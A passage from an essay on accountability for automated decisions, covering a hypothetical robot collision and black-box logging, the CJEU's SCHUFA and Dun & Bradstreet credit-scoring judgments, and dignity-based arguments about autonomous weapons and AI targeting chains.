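A collision between two robots is a harder test. Suppose that delivery robots A and B, from different manufacturers, stop where two hospital corridors cross. A goes when the other robot sends a message that it will give way. B gives way, but if the other robot has not moved after two seconds, B assumes that it is parked and goes. Both rules are reasonable. On this occasion the wireless network delays B's message:

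| Time | What happens | A's recorder | B's recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | B sends "You go first" | Standing still | Decision: give way |
| 1.9 s | The message reaches A | No entry | No entry |
| 2.0 s | Both robots set off | Decision: go. Reason: other robot is giving way | Decision: go. Reason: other robot is not moving |
| 3.0 s | They collide | Next reading: stopped | Next reading: stopped |

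Even when the logs include decisions and reasons, as level 4 requires, you have to read both logs to see that each robot predicted the other would stand still, because each log on its own shows a robot that followed its rules. Together, the logs provide much more information than Eisen had about the two booksellers' programs, but three things are missing.

Investigators would not see the delayed message, because the 2022 draft for the black box has no dedicated field for messages between machines. A manufacturer could record them in a field that the draft leaves free for manufacturers, but another might use a different format or leave them out. Unless the logs show when B sent the message and when A received it, B seems to have broken a promise for no reason. Investigators would also need an identifier to match the two entries, like the order numbers in the stock market's audit trail.

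An investigator would also learn little from the logs about each robot's model of the other. A treats an offer to give way as permanent, while B takes two seconds of stillness as a sign that the other robot is staying put. The reason "Other robot is not moving" is true, but it does not show that B had stopped treating its own offer as binding. An investigator could learn this from a "What would you do if …?" function, but only if they thought to ask B about a robot that hesitates for two seconds.

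Finally, the robots have no common clock. The draft includes both the robot's time and the recorder's, in case they differ, but nothing synchronizes either with another robot's clock. As with the stock market's records, a clock error can reverse the apparent order of events. If B's clock runs three seconds slow, B will seem to have already been crossing when A drove into it.

The collision could help align the clocks, since it stopped both robots at the same instant. But with readings every two seconds, each log only places the collision within a two-second window, so the alignment could be wrong by up to two seconds in either direction, which is as long as B's entire wait. Recording acceleration many times a second would largely solve this, because both logs would then contain the same sharp jolt.

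The collision had several causes by the test used in Rose's case. It would not have happened if the message had arrived at once, if B had waited a second longer, or if A had ignored messages more than a second old. However, A could calculate a message's age from its timestamp only if the two clocks agreed. Soft bumpers and a low speed limit would make such collisions nearly harmless and, like a circuit breaker, would work without anyone having to explain what went wrong.

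The IEEE draft does not address this kind of case directly. It scores one system at a time, and its levels for investigators concern the log of a single robot. At the lowest level for the public, a machine must identify itself when it begins to interact with "another agent", which could include another robot. That would tell A what B is, but not what B will do next. Winfield and colleagues ask, without answering, whether something such as a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand its emergent behaviour.

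*Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (2025) finds that many current robots are still not transparent enough. It likewise proposes criteria for the algorithms, functions, decisions and ethical principles of a single system. A robot could meet all of these criteria without recording a message from another robot in a form that investigators could match to the sender's record. Designers of logs for AI agents face a similar problem.

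The hospital could fill the gap itself. The IEEE draft defines an autonomous system broadly enough that the hospital could treat its whole fleet as a single system. It could then require every supplier to log messages in the same format and use the same clock. On a public pavement, where the robots might belong to competing delivery companies, nobody could do this without a regulator or an industry agreement.

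### Héder's argument that much opacity is intrinsic

The philosopher Mihály Héder thinks that some opacity would remain no matter how well engineers designed and documented their machines. *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences* (Héder, 2020) starts from the Moral Machine, an online survey that asks whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. People have made more than 40 million choices in it, each between two known outcomes. The engineers who design a car never know the outcomes so precisely. A human driver can at least judge the situation when it arises. Without a driver, the engineers have to make all the moral decisions in advance, though they cannot fully predict even their own machine's behavior.

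He gives several reasons for this. A car consists of layers, from the hardware up to the driving software, and each layer limits but does not fully determine what the one above it can do. The software can also drive the car into conditions that damage the hardware it runs on. Computer chips slow down when they get hot, so the same car may recognise the same scene better on a cool day. A pale grey car may have more accidents than an otherwise identical yellow one because pedestrians notice it less, yet colour is not part of the software's design. People also react unpredictably. If a car swerves left to avoid a pedestrian, the pedestrian may jump left too. Héder mentions in passing that other autonomous vehicles create the same uncertainty, and B setting off at the same moment as A is an example.

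Héder's argument is convincing about predicting a machine's behaviour, but the black box is for reconstructing that behaviour afterwards. No engineer can know in advance how hot a chip will be on a particular afternoon, but a recorder can store the temperature so that an investigator can check whether the chip had slowed down. A machine can therefore be opaque to its designers in Héder's sense and still allow good traceability after an accident.

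The distinction does not fully answer him, because designers also have to choose in advance what to record. If nobody suspects that paint matters, the log will have no field for it. Someone investigating a single accident would probably never think of the colour, though a regulator comparing thousands of accidents might. In Rose's case, the log contained the faulty readings, but it took the cleaner to explain them.

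Another reply is that nobody needs complete transparency. Charisi and colleagues ask only that a machine be transparent to each group "to the extent and in a manner sufficient for their needs". The investigators of the exoskeleton did not know why the power had failed, but they could recommend a fail-safe because they knew that the frame freezes without power. Similarly, an investigator of the hospital collision would not need a complete account of either robot's software.

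This seems right, but designers then have to know what people will need. The IEEE working group admitted that it sometimes struggled to foresee what anyone would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require. Foreseeing this is even harder when an accident is partly caused by a machine that the designers have never seen.

Héder proposes testing machines with people to find out which ones people feel able to predict. Engineers could test robots with each other in the same way, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A hospital with ten robot models has 55 possible pairings, including pairs of the same model, and groups of three would add more. The tests would also have to vary the network delay to reproduce the collision between A and B.

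How much transparency is enough also depends on what the investigation is for. Air accident investigators look for ways to prevent the next accident and, as Winfield and colleagues point out, normally work separately from anyone who assigns blame. An investigator with that aim could recommend that B wait for a reply before it moves, without finding out which robot's clock was wrong. But if the collision had broken a patient's hip, a court dividing the damages between the two manufacturers might need to know which clock was wrong.

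## The SCHUFA credit score: a decision made by two companies' machines

After the hospital collision, an investigator could read both robots' logs. When a loan application is rejected, often one company has computed the applicant's credit score and another has acted on it, and she may not learn the reasons from either. In 2018 a woman identified in court papers as OQ complained about this to a German data protection authority. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. The court ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. In February 2025 it ruled on what a company must explain to the person it has scored.

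### A refusal without reasons

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells its business customers how likely a consumer is to pay. To calculate a score, it groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as they did. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much each counted because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

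The lender could not have helped her much either, because a company that buys a score generally does not receive the calculation behind it. The lender had made its decision without knowing the reasons for it. SCHUFA knew the reasons but denied that it had decided anything.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

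### Why the score counts as a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

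SCHUFA maintained that it had made no decision. The CJEU disagreed, roughly for these reasons:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble includes measures that significantly affect a person, and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The word is broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated processing of personal data.
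3. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score significantly affects the applicant.
4. Therefore, producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU also considered what would follow if only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, and the lender would have owed it but been unable to supply it. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22.

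The judgment also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human at the end. Following earlier work by legal scholars, the philosopher Bram Vaassen had warned in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) that even minimal human involvement could free a company from its duty to inform people. Suppose a bank clerk looks at each score and refuses nearly everyone whose score is low. On the CJEU's reasoning, Article 22 still applies, because the automated decision happened at SCHUFA before she opened the file. Her involvement would change that only if she gave real weight to other factors.

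A weakness of this test is that it depends on what somebody else does with the score. SCHUFA might send the same score to one bank that always follows it and to another that treats it as one factor among many. It would then have made a decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second, although its machine did the same thing in both, and it may not know which bank is which. The finding that banks refuse "in almost all cases" made OQ's case easy, and the CJEU did not say how much less reliance would still meet the test.

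Cases that involve more companies are harder. Suppose a landlord's program adds up scores from three companies, for credit, fraud risk and past tenancies, and refuses anyone whose total is too low. The landlord's refusal would be an automated decision, but no single score would determine it. Each of the three companies could reply, as SCHUFA did, that it only supplies information, and this time a court might agree. The applicant would then be in OQ's position, because the landlord would owe her an explanation but wouldn't have one.

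The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring authorised what SCHUFA did. The Wiesbaden court had doubted this, partly because the statute regulated how companies use a score and not how they produce one. The judgment was still important as a precedent because it was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out.

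### What a company has to explain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), when CK asked why, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". This explanation was vague, and the score the company also sent her did not match the refusal, because it indicated that her credit standing was very good.

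In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the company had already done its duty, although it had told her nothing more since the ruling. She went back to court, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included the personal data used in the calculation, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company also had to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

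The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how automated decision-making works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. If CK's real profile differed from the one she had received, the company also had to explain the difference. The company must do all this even if the calculation is complicated.

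But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as it stood. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is short and clear enough. It suggested instead that the Austrian judges might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that the operator would have accepted her if she had lived at her address a year longer.

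Most customers would find a sentence like that much more useful than a formula, but they cannot check it. The expert wanted CK to be able to verify the explanation, while the CJEU mainly wanted her to be able to understand it and contest the decision. CK had good reason to want both, because the first information she received seems to have been wrong.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that wants to withhold information because it is a trade secret, or because it contains other people's data, must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not settle the balance in advance. A judge can therefore compare the company's short explanation with the real calculation, even if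 the customer never sees it.

This depends on someone being willing to litigate. More than five years passed between CK's victory in 2019 and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. The phone contract would have cost her about €640 over that time.

### An applicant with a score of 58

One company's openness may achieve little. In an invented example, a lender refuses every applicant with a credit score below 60 and publishes this rule in full. An applicant with a score of 58 knows exactly why the lender refused her, and the lender has nothing left to disclose, but she does not know how to gain the two points she needs.

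Suppose that the agency's secret formula starts at 55. It adds one point for each year at the current address and one for every two years since the person opened her oldest account. It subtracts three points for each credit card after the second, and two for each loan application that she made in the previous 12 months. The applicant has lived at her address for three years, opened her oldest account 20 years ago, has four credit cards, and had already applied for two loans. Her score is therefore

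55 + 3 + 10 − 6 − 4 = 58.

If she applies again next month, the refused application will count against her too. The table shows what some sensible-looking preparations would achieve:

| What she does before applying again | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | Refused |
| Closes her newest card | 59 | Refused |
| Closes her two newest cards | 62 | Accepted |
| Closes her two oldest cards, which leaves an 8-year-old account as her oldest | 56 | Refused |
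| Moves to a cheaper flat | 53 | Refused |
| Tries two other lenders first, without success | 52 | Refused |

Only one of these works. Moving to a cheaper flat would make it easier for her to repay a loan, but it lowers her score by three points. Trying other lenders is even worse, because each application lowers her score and makes the next refusal more likely. If a refusal leads her to apply elsewhere, her score falls again. As with the fly book, two simple rules form a loop that neither company designed, although this loop also depends on a person's decisions.

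She needs information from both companies. The lender's rule explains little on its own, like one seller's pricing rule in the fly book case. She could learn from the agency that a card lowers her score by three points, but not whether three more points would be enough for this lender, because each lender may choose its own threshold. The CJEU's first judgment matters because it lets her demand the agency's part of the explanation.

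Even then, an explanation of a past decision is not always good advice. With one card fewer she would have scored 61, so the agency could truthfully tell her, in the form the CJEU suggested, that closing one card would have changed the result. But if she closes one card and applies again, she will get 59. To plan, she needs to know how the formula will treat her next application.

Besides protecting their business, agencies have reason to keep scoring details secret so that people can't manipulate their scores. If everyone knew that a third credit card lowered their score by three points, people might close cards just before applying for credit without becoming any more likely to repay, and the score would predict repayment less well. This is a fair reason to withhold the exact weight of a factor that people can easily manipulate. The reason is much weaker for a factor such as missed payments,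 since a person who starts paying her bills on time to improve her score is doing what lenders want.

### Article 22 and Article 86 since the judgments

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in the data protection part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would specify when companies may make automated decisions, and would let them rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. That would help lenders, who would otherwise have to show why an automated decision is necessary for a loan contract when bank employees could make it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

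EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that talks on a final text can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) gives February as the expected date. Until the EU adopts an amendment, Article 22 remains in force as the CJEU interpreted it.

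Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for scoring people's credit. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose bank really considered other things besides her score.

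However, Article 86 directs her to the organisation that uses the system, which for a loan is normally the lender. The lender in the example could reply that the score was decisive and that her 58 was below the cutoff of 60. That might well be a sufficient account of the system's role, but she would still have to ask the agency, under the GDPR, about her credit cards.

It is also unclear when applicants can start using Article 86. The Council gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives December 2, 2027, as the new start date for certain obligations concerning high-risk systems of this kind. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations but refers to the same category of systems,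 so lawyers could argue either way about whether an applicant can already rely on it.

### Self-advocacy and hidden options

The CJEU based both judgments on data protection law and did not need to ask whether keeping someone uninformed violates her dignity. Philosophers have made several arguments that bear on this question, though not all of them use the word "dignity".

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation based on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. This is people's interest in being able to represent their needs and values to those who make decisions about them, and to act on those needs and values within the institution. It is especially important in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid. To speak up for themselves, people need to know which rule and which facts led to the decision,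 and what is supposed to justify the rule. They lack this knowledge when decisions are opaque. Vredenburgh thinks that institutions can provide explanations without too great a burden, and concludes that people have a right to them.

OQ had not chosen SCHUFA, and she could hardly avoid it if lenders relied on its scores. She believed some of her data were wrong, but without knowing what counted toward her score, she could not tell whether an error was the reason she was refused the loan.

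An inspector with access to the formula cannot fully speak for an applicant. The inspector could find mistakes that no applicant would notice, and could do so for millions of people at once, but would not know that an applicant missed a payment in May because she was in hospital. Only she could explain that, and she has no reason to mention it unless she learns that the payment counted.

Vaassen's argument concerns what people can do before a decision. He calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she cannot grasp what causes its results. She then doesn't know how to change those results, and so misses ways of affecting her own future. Vaassen imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects candidates for all government jobs. It is more reliable than any alternative, applicants trust it and can demand a second opinion, and the government answers for its mistakes. But nobody knows how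 it weighs the answers in its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to work for better grades or go abroad for a year, so she cannot sensibly weigh that ambition against having a family or learning the sitar. Vaassen concludes that even a fair and accurate system can undermine people's autonomy if it is opaque. Opacity also makes them less responsible for the outcome, since they did not know how to achieve it.

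The applicant with 58 points is in much the same situation. The example also supports Vaassen's point that telling her about the single smallest change may not be enough, because what counts as small depends on her life. One person can easily close two cards, while another needs them and would rather wait until her old loan applications drop out of the calculation. Vaassen would give people a range of realistic options, though he leaves open whether this is feasible. He also suggests that a company could often find these options by varying the inputs and observing the results, without revealing the formula.

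The two arguments differ most when a person can do nothing to change the result. CK's score apparently depended partly on her date of birth and sex. An explanation of this would not have shown her how to improve her score, though it might have spared her some wasted effort. But it would have given her something to object to, and Vredenburgh's argument protects the ability to object.

Ruth Macklin could accept all of this and deny that dignity is involved, because Vaassen writes about autonomy and Vredenburgh about an interest. The connection to dignity is closest on the relational view, which holds that a person's dignity includes the standing to make claims on others. A company that knows why it gave someone a low score and will not tell her prevents her from responding to it. It treats her as someone it owes no explanation, even if the score is accurate and a full explanation would not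 have changed the result. On this view, the wrong is how the company treats her, not the opacity itself. A company that could not explain its score would not be withholding anything, though one could still criticise it for using that score to make serious decisions about people.

### Judged by other people's records

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* that systems such as credit scoring sort people into ready-made categories. These systems use data about other people's past behaviour and ignore what is unique about each person. This could violate human dignity under the object formula, which forbids treating a person as a mere object. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues see a choice between efficiency and recognising the individual. The same concern would apply to AI agents that came to rank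 people without anyone asking for a score.

A simple calculation shows what an applicant might complain about. Suppose that a lender makes €500 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €5,000 on one that she does not. If a customer repays with probability *p*, lending is profitable when

500 × p > 5,000 × (1 − p),

which means when *p* is greater than 10/11, or about 91 percent. If 90 percent of people with a score of 58 repay their loans, the lender will refuse all of them, although nine out of ten would have paid. The lender has made no statistical mistake. But a woman who would have repaid every cent loses the loan because of what one in ten similar people did.

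Orwat and colleagues mention a Finnish case involving such a complaint. The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited a lender from basing automated credit decisions solely on characteristics that discrimination law protects. It also criticised the practice of judging one person's creditworthiness from statistics about others.

Taken literally, the second criticism would rule out far too much. Nobody can observe whether a loan will be repaid, so every lender has to generalise from past cases, including a bank manager who trusts people with steady jobs. A score also isn't necessarily based only on other people. The applicant's own missed payments are facts about her, and other people's records only help to estimate what those facts predict. A more defensible complaint, which Orwat and colleagues also make, is that a fully automated decision usually takes no further information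 about the person into account. The woman with 58 points might have a signed contract for a better job, but the formula doesn't include it. The rights to give her view and to have a human intervene are meant for such cases.

The argument would also apply if the agency published its whole formula, because the agency would still judge applicants by group data. Orwat and colleagues separately argue that people cannot meaningfully consent to a treatment when they don't know the criteria. This matters under Article 22, where explicit consent is one of the exceptions, because an applicant who ticks a box to allow automated scoring may have little idea what she has agreed to.

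Orwat and colleagues trace Article 22 to the aim of protecting people from being treated as mere objects. In 2022 they doubted that it still achieved this, because its exceptions made it look more like a set of conditions for automated decisions than a prohibition. A year later the CJEU called it a prohibition in principle. The exceptions remain, though, and the CJEU did not say whether a lender could rely on the contract exception for an ordinary loan.

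### The objection that people are opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for transparent algorithms often apply a double standard. As Vaassen describes their argument, human beings and bureaucracies can be as complex and mysterious as a program. People accept decisions from judges and committee members without understanding how their brains work. A rejected job applicant, for example, may be told only that her references were unconvincing. If that reason is enough from a committee, it is hard to see why a machine's decision should need a fuller explanation.

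This is a good objection to demanding complete access to a program, but not to the CJEU's second judgment, which requires roughly what a decent committee would provide. The company must give the main reasons in plain language, and the CJEU thought a bare formula would be a poor substitute. Vaassen's argument also avoids a double standard, because it applies equally to people. A committee that kept its criteria secret would leave candidates as unable to prepare as GOV-1 does.

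The comparison with brains also doesn't fit OQ's case, because SCHUFA knew its factors and weights and chose not to reveal them, while nobody can read a judge's reasons off his neurons. A closer parallel is a bank manager who turns a customer down on the advice of someone he trusts, and tells her that the adviser will not give his reasons. Few people would accept this just because the adviser's brain is also hard to understand.

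Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2021 that a double standard is sometimes justified, with algorithms held to higher requirements than people. Orwat and colleagues give reasons that could support this. A prejudiced loan officer harms her own customers, while a scoring program applies the same rule to everyone it scores, so a small error can affect a large part of the population. They also argue that people interpret a situation and can justify their decisions, whereas an algorithm cannot give reasons and a human has to interpret and defend its results.

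The argument from scale is convincing, but the contrast between human reasons and machine results is less so, because people often give reasons that are not the real ones. Vaassen mentions hiring committees that unknowingly rate applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. Such a committee could sincerely say the references were weak. A program is easier to test, since an inspector can enter the same application under two names and compare the scores. This is hard to do with a committee that remembers the first application. This suggests holding programs to a higher standard partly because they can meet it, and it is also a reason to trust human explanations less.

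A related problem affects the right to human intervention when two companies share a decision. Suppose the woman with 58 points asks the lender for a human review, and the employee who takes the case can see only her score and the threshold. He knows no more than she does about why her score is low, so he cannot tell whether her new job would make up for whatever lowered it. He may well confirm the refusal because he has nothing else to go on.

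## Autonomous weapons and linked targeting systems

An officer who approves an air strike may know little about how the target was chosen, much like the lender's employee who sees only a score and a threshold. Before the request reaches her, software has combined reports from satellites and drones, matched them with a database of known buildings and proposed a target. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such a weapon wrongs the people it kills even when the laws of war allow soldiers to kill them. They also disagree about who should be held responsible when it kills the wrong people.

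### From the sensor to the weapon

The American military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, as Hudson (2026) explains in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. Military staff can plan a strike in the same program by clicking, dragging and dropping, which turns hours or days of work into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Much about Maven is secret, but a targeting chain of this kind generally has these links:

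| Link | What happens | What the approving officer can see | What she can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites, drones and radars record a place | An image, perhaps with its date | What has changed since then |
| Data fusion | Software merges reports that seem to concern the same thing and adds what a database holds about it | One symbol on a map, with a label | Whether two reports that agree come from the same source |
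| Target recommendation | Software proposes or ranks targets | A place on a list, perhaps with a score | Why this building ranks above another |
| Weapon | A missile flies to fixed coordinates, or a drone searches an area for a target | The coordinates or the area | Who has arrived there since the launch |

Suppose an analyst labelled a building a barracks ten years ago. A drone operator who sees the label reports "activity at the barracks", and the fusion software counts this report as a second source. An officer using the software now sees a barracks confirmed by two sources, although only one person ever judged what the building was. She could discover this by opening the original reports, but the software saves time by sparing her that work.

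Recognition software also makes mistakes. Air Force Times reported that, according to Pentagon figures from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved a great deal since then, but the officer would need to know its current accuracy in the weather at the time to judge how far to trust a recommendation.

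The officer can stop some of these mistakes. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine recognition software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A person watching the video sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If engineers put the same software into an autonomous weapon that is out of radio range, nobody can correct the mistake. The person in this example can catch the mistake because it is visible in the video. An officer looking at a sharp, accurate picture of a building cannot tell from it that the building's label is out of date.

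Wood and Rebera also point out that people may trust a machine too readily or intervene too slowly, and that their capacity for judgment can be exhausted. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war against Iran, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is an average of about one every four minutes. Many officers worked in parallel, and planners had presumably chosen some targets before the war, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular strike.

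### What drone swarms change

A drone swarm is a group of drones that adjust to each other's movements and messages without a person directing each one. Its commander might approve an area and a task, such as destroying the missile launchers in a valley, and leave the drones to divide up the targets. The commander then does not approve any specific target, and the choice of target may not come from any single drone either.

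Suppose that each of 50 drones has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a passing bus for a launcher, and that the drones treat any detection by one of them as established. One mistake is then enough to send the swarm after the bus. If the drones make mistakes independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

An engineer who tested a single drone would find an error rate of 1 percent and might think the swarm safe. If the swarm attacked only after two drones had reported a launcher, the chance of it attacking a bus by mistake would fall to about 9 percent. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because drones that run the same software and look at the same bus are likely to make the same mistake.

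Swarms also make attacks harder to investigate. A drone that explodes destroys its flight recorder. If an enemy jams the radio link, the commander cannot call off the attack, and investigators have no record of the drones' last messages. When two opposing swarms meet, they form a system of interacting machines that nobody designed and neither side could have tested.

Activists say armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a large scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their use may be limited partly because automatic targeting still works badly. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that it captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

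### Killing without human deliberation

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that nobody should delegate the decision to kill to a machine, however accurate it is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing a person is arbitrary unless somebody has considered whether it is justified in this case.
2. Considering this requires an understanding of what a human life is worth. A machine only checks whether certain conditions hold.
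3. When an autonomous weapon selects and kills a person, nobody has considered whether that killing is justified.
4. Therefore the killing is arbitrary, even if the person was a lawful target.

Asaro compares this to a court, where a defendant has a right to human judgment as well as to a correct verdict. Weizenbaum made much the same point about judges in 1976. The third step is the most disputable, because the commander and the programmers may have thought hard about which people the weapon should attack. Asaro has to say that deliberating in advance about a type of person does not count as deliberating about the particular person it attacks.

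In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. He emphasized how they treat the person they kill. Sensors turn the person into data, software compares the data with a profile, and nobody considers whether there is an alternative to killing. The person also has no one to plead with, whereas a soldier can respond to a plea for mercy, though he may ignore it. This argument is close to the relational view of dignity.

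The legal scholar Roger Brownsword is more concerned with how autonomous weapons affect everyone else. In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, he holds that people express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing, and concludes that these weapons might indirectly diminish respect for dignity and the right to life. This conclusion is partly a prediction about society, so evidence could refute it, unlike Asaro's argument, which does not depend on accident statistics.

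### The 2006 ruling on hijacked aircraft

Some opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to a German judgment about passenger planes. A 2005 German law allowed the defence minister to have a plane shot down if someone was going to use it as a weapon and nothing else would stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this provision on February 15, 2006.

The Court relied partly on limits to the domestic powers of the armed forces, but it also applied the object formula. It held that if the state killed innocent passengers and crew to save people on the ground, it would use them as mere objects of a rescue operation. The constitution protects life regardless of how long it will last, so it did not matter that they would probably die within minutes anyway. The Court added that officials on the ground would rarely know for certain what was happening on board. It saw no violation of dignity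 in shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers, since this would hold them responsible for a danger they had created.

The ruling appeals to opponents of autonomous weapons because it makes dignity a limit that no number of saved lives can override, but it supports them less than it seems to. The Court found a violation even though the German law left the decision to a minister, who could deliberate as much as time allowed. The passengers were turned into objects because innocent people were sacrificed for the sake of others, which is equally wrong whether a pilot or a program fires the missile. The Court's remarks about the attackers also suggest that a soldier who takes part in an attack does not become a mere object when somebody shoots back.

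The Court was also considering emergencies in peacetime. The laws of war permit an attack that will incidentally kill civilians if the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Applying the ruling directly to war would therefore forbid most bombing of cities, whether people or machines chose the targets. The Court's concern about deciding from a distance, on uncertain information, is easier to apply to war, but it covers any targeting chain, including one in which a human makes the final decision.

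### Objections to the dignity argument, and replies

A person killed by an ordinary bomb does not seem to die with more dignity than one killed by an autonomous drone. A bomber crew at night cannot see the people below or hear them plead. Even seeing the target may not help much, since remote drone pilots, who watch people on video from thousands of miles away, show moral disengagement and fewer inhibitions about killing, according to research Ulgen cites in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*.

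Defenders of the argument can reply that somebody at least decided to bomb that place at that time. The poet Robert Graves, who fought in the First World War, recalls in *Goodbye to All That* seeing through his telescopic sight a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. Graves noticed a reason for mercy that no list of lawful targets would contain, the kind of judgment Asaro wants to preserve. On Heyns's view, the German had a chance that a machine would not have given him, even though he died. It is hard to say how much that chance was worth to him, since he never knew about it.

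The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objected in 2016 that the argument doesn't single out autonomous weapons. If killing without individual consideration violates dignity, then artillery, long-range missiles and landmines violate it too. He thinks writers on the subject have inflated the concept of dignity. One can agree that landmines violate dignity, since a mine kills whoever steps on it without anyone having decided on that person's death. Artillery is a harder case, because a gunner who shells a wood where enemy soldiers probably are has considered none of them individually, yet few people who oppose autonomous weapons want to ban artillery. Asaro's first step therefore needs a weaker standard, such as a human decision about a particular place and time. An autonomous drone that searches one small field for ten minutes might meet it.

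In 2019 Amanda Sharkey, who had earlier examined care robots, agreed that autonomous weapons can violate human dignity in several ways, but thought that other weapons and technologies do too. For this reason, and because "dignity" is ambiguous, she advised opponents of the weapons to use several kinds of argument. Two examples are doubts about whether the machines can follow the laws of war and the worry that they will make wars more likely.

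The most serious objection to the dignity argument is that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, since they do not fear for their lives or want revenge. Suppose that a campaign would kill 100 civilians if humans made the decisions and 60 if autonomous weapons did. Someone who rejects the weapons on grounds of dignity has to justify the 40 additional deaths to the victims' families.

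Current evidence does little to support Arkin's prediction. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the casualty-recording group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when American forces began using AI in targeting there, and saw no evidence that AI had reduced harm. The fighting may also have changed, so this does not prove that AI caused the increase. The analysis covers early software, and later machines could still do better.

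If they do, armies could often use the same software to warn a human who still makes the decision, as in Wood and Rebera's example of the unarmed man. That might save most of the 40 without giving up human judgment. This would not help when the machine is safer because it reacts faster than a person.

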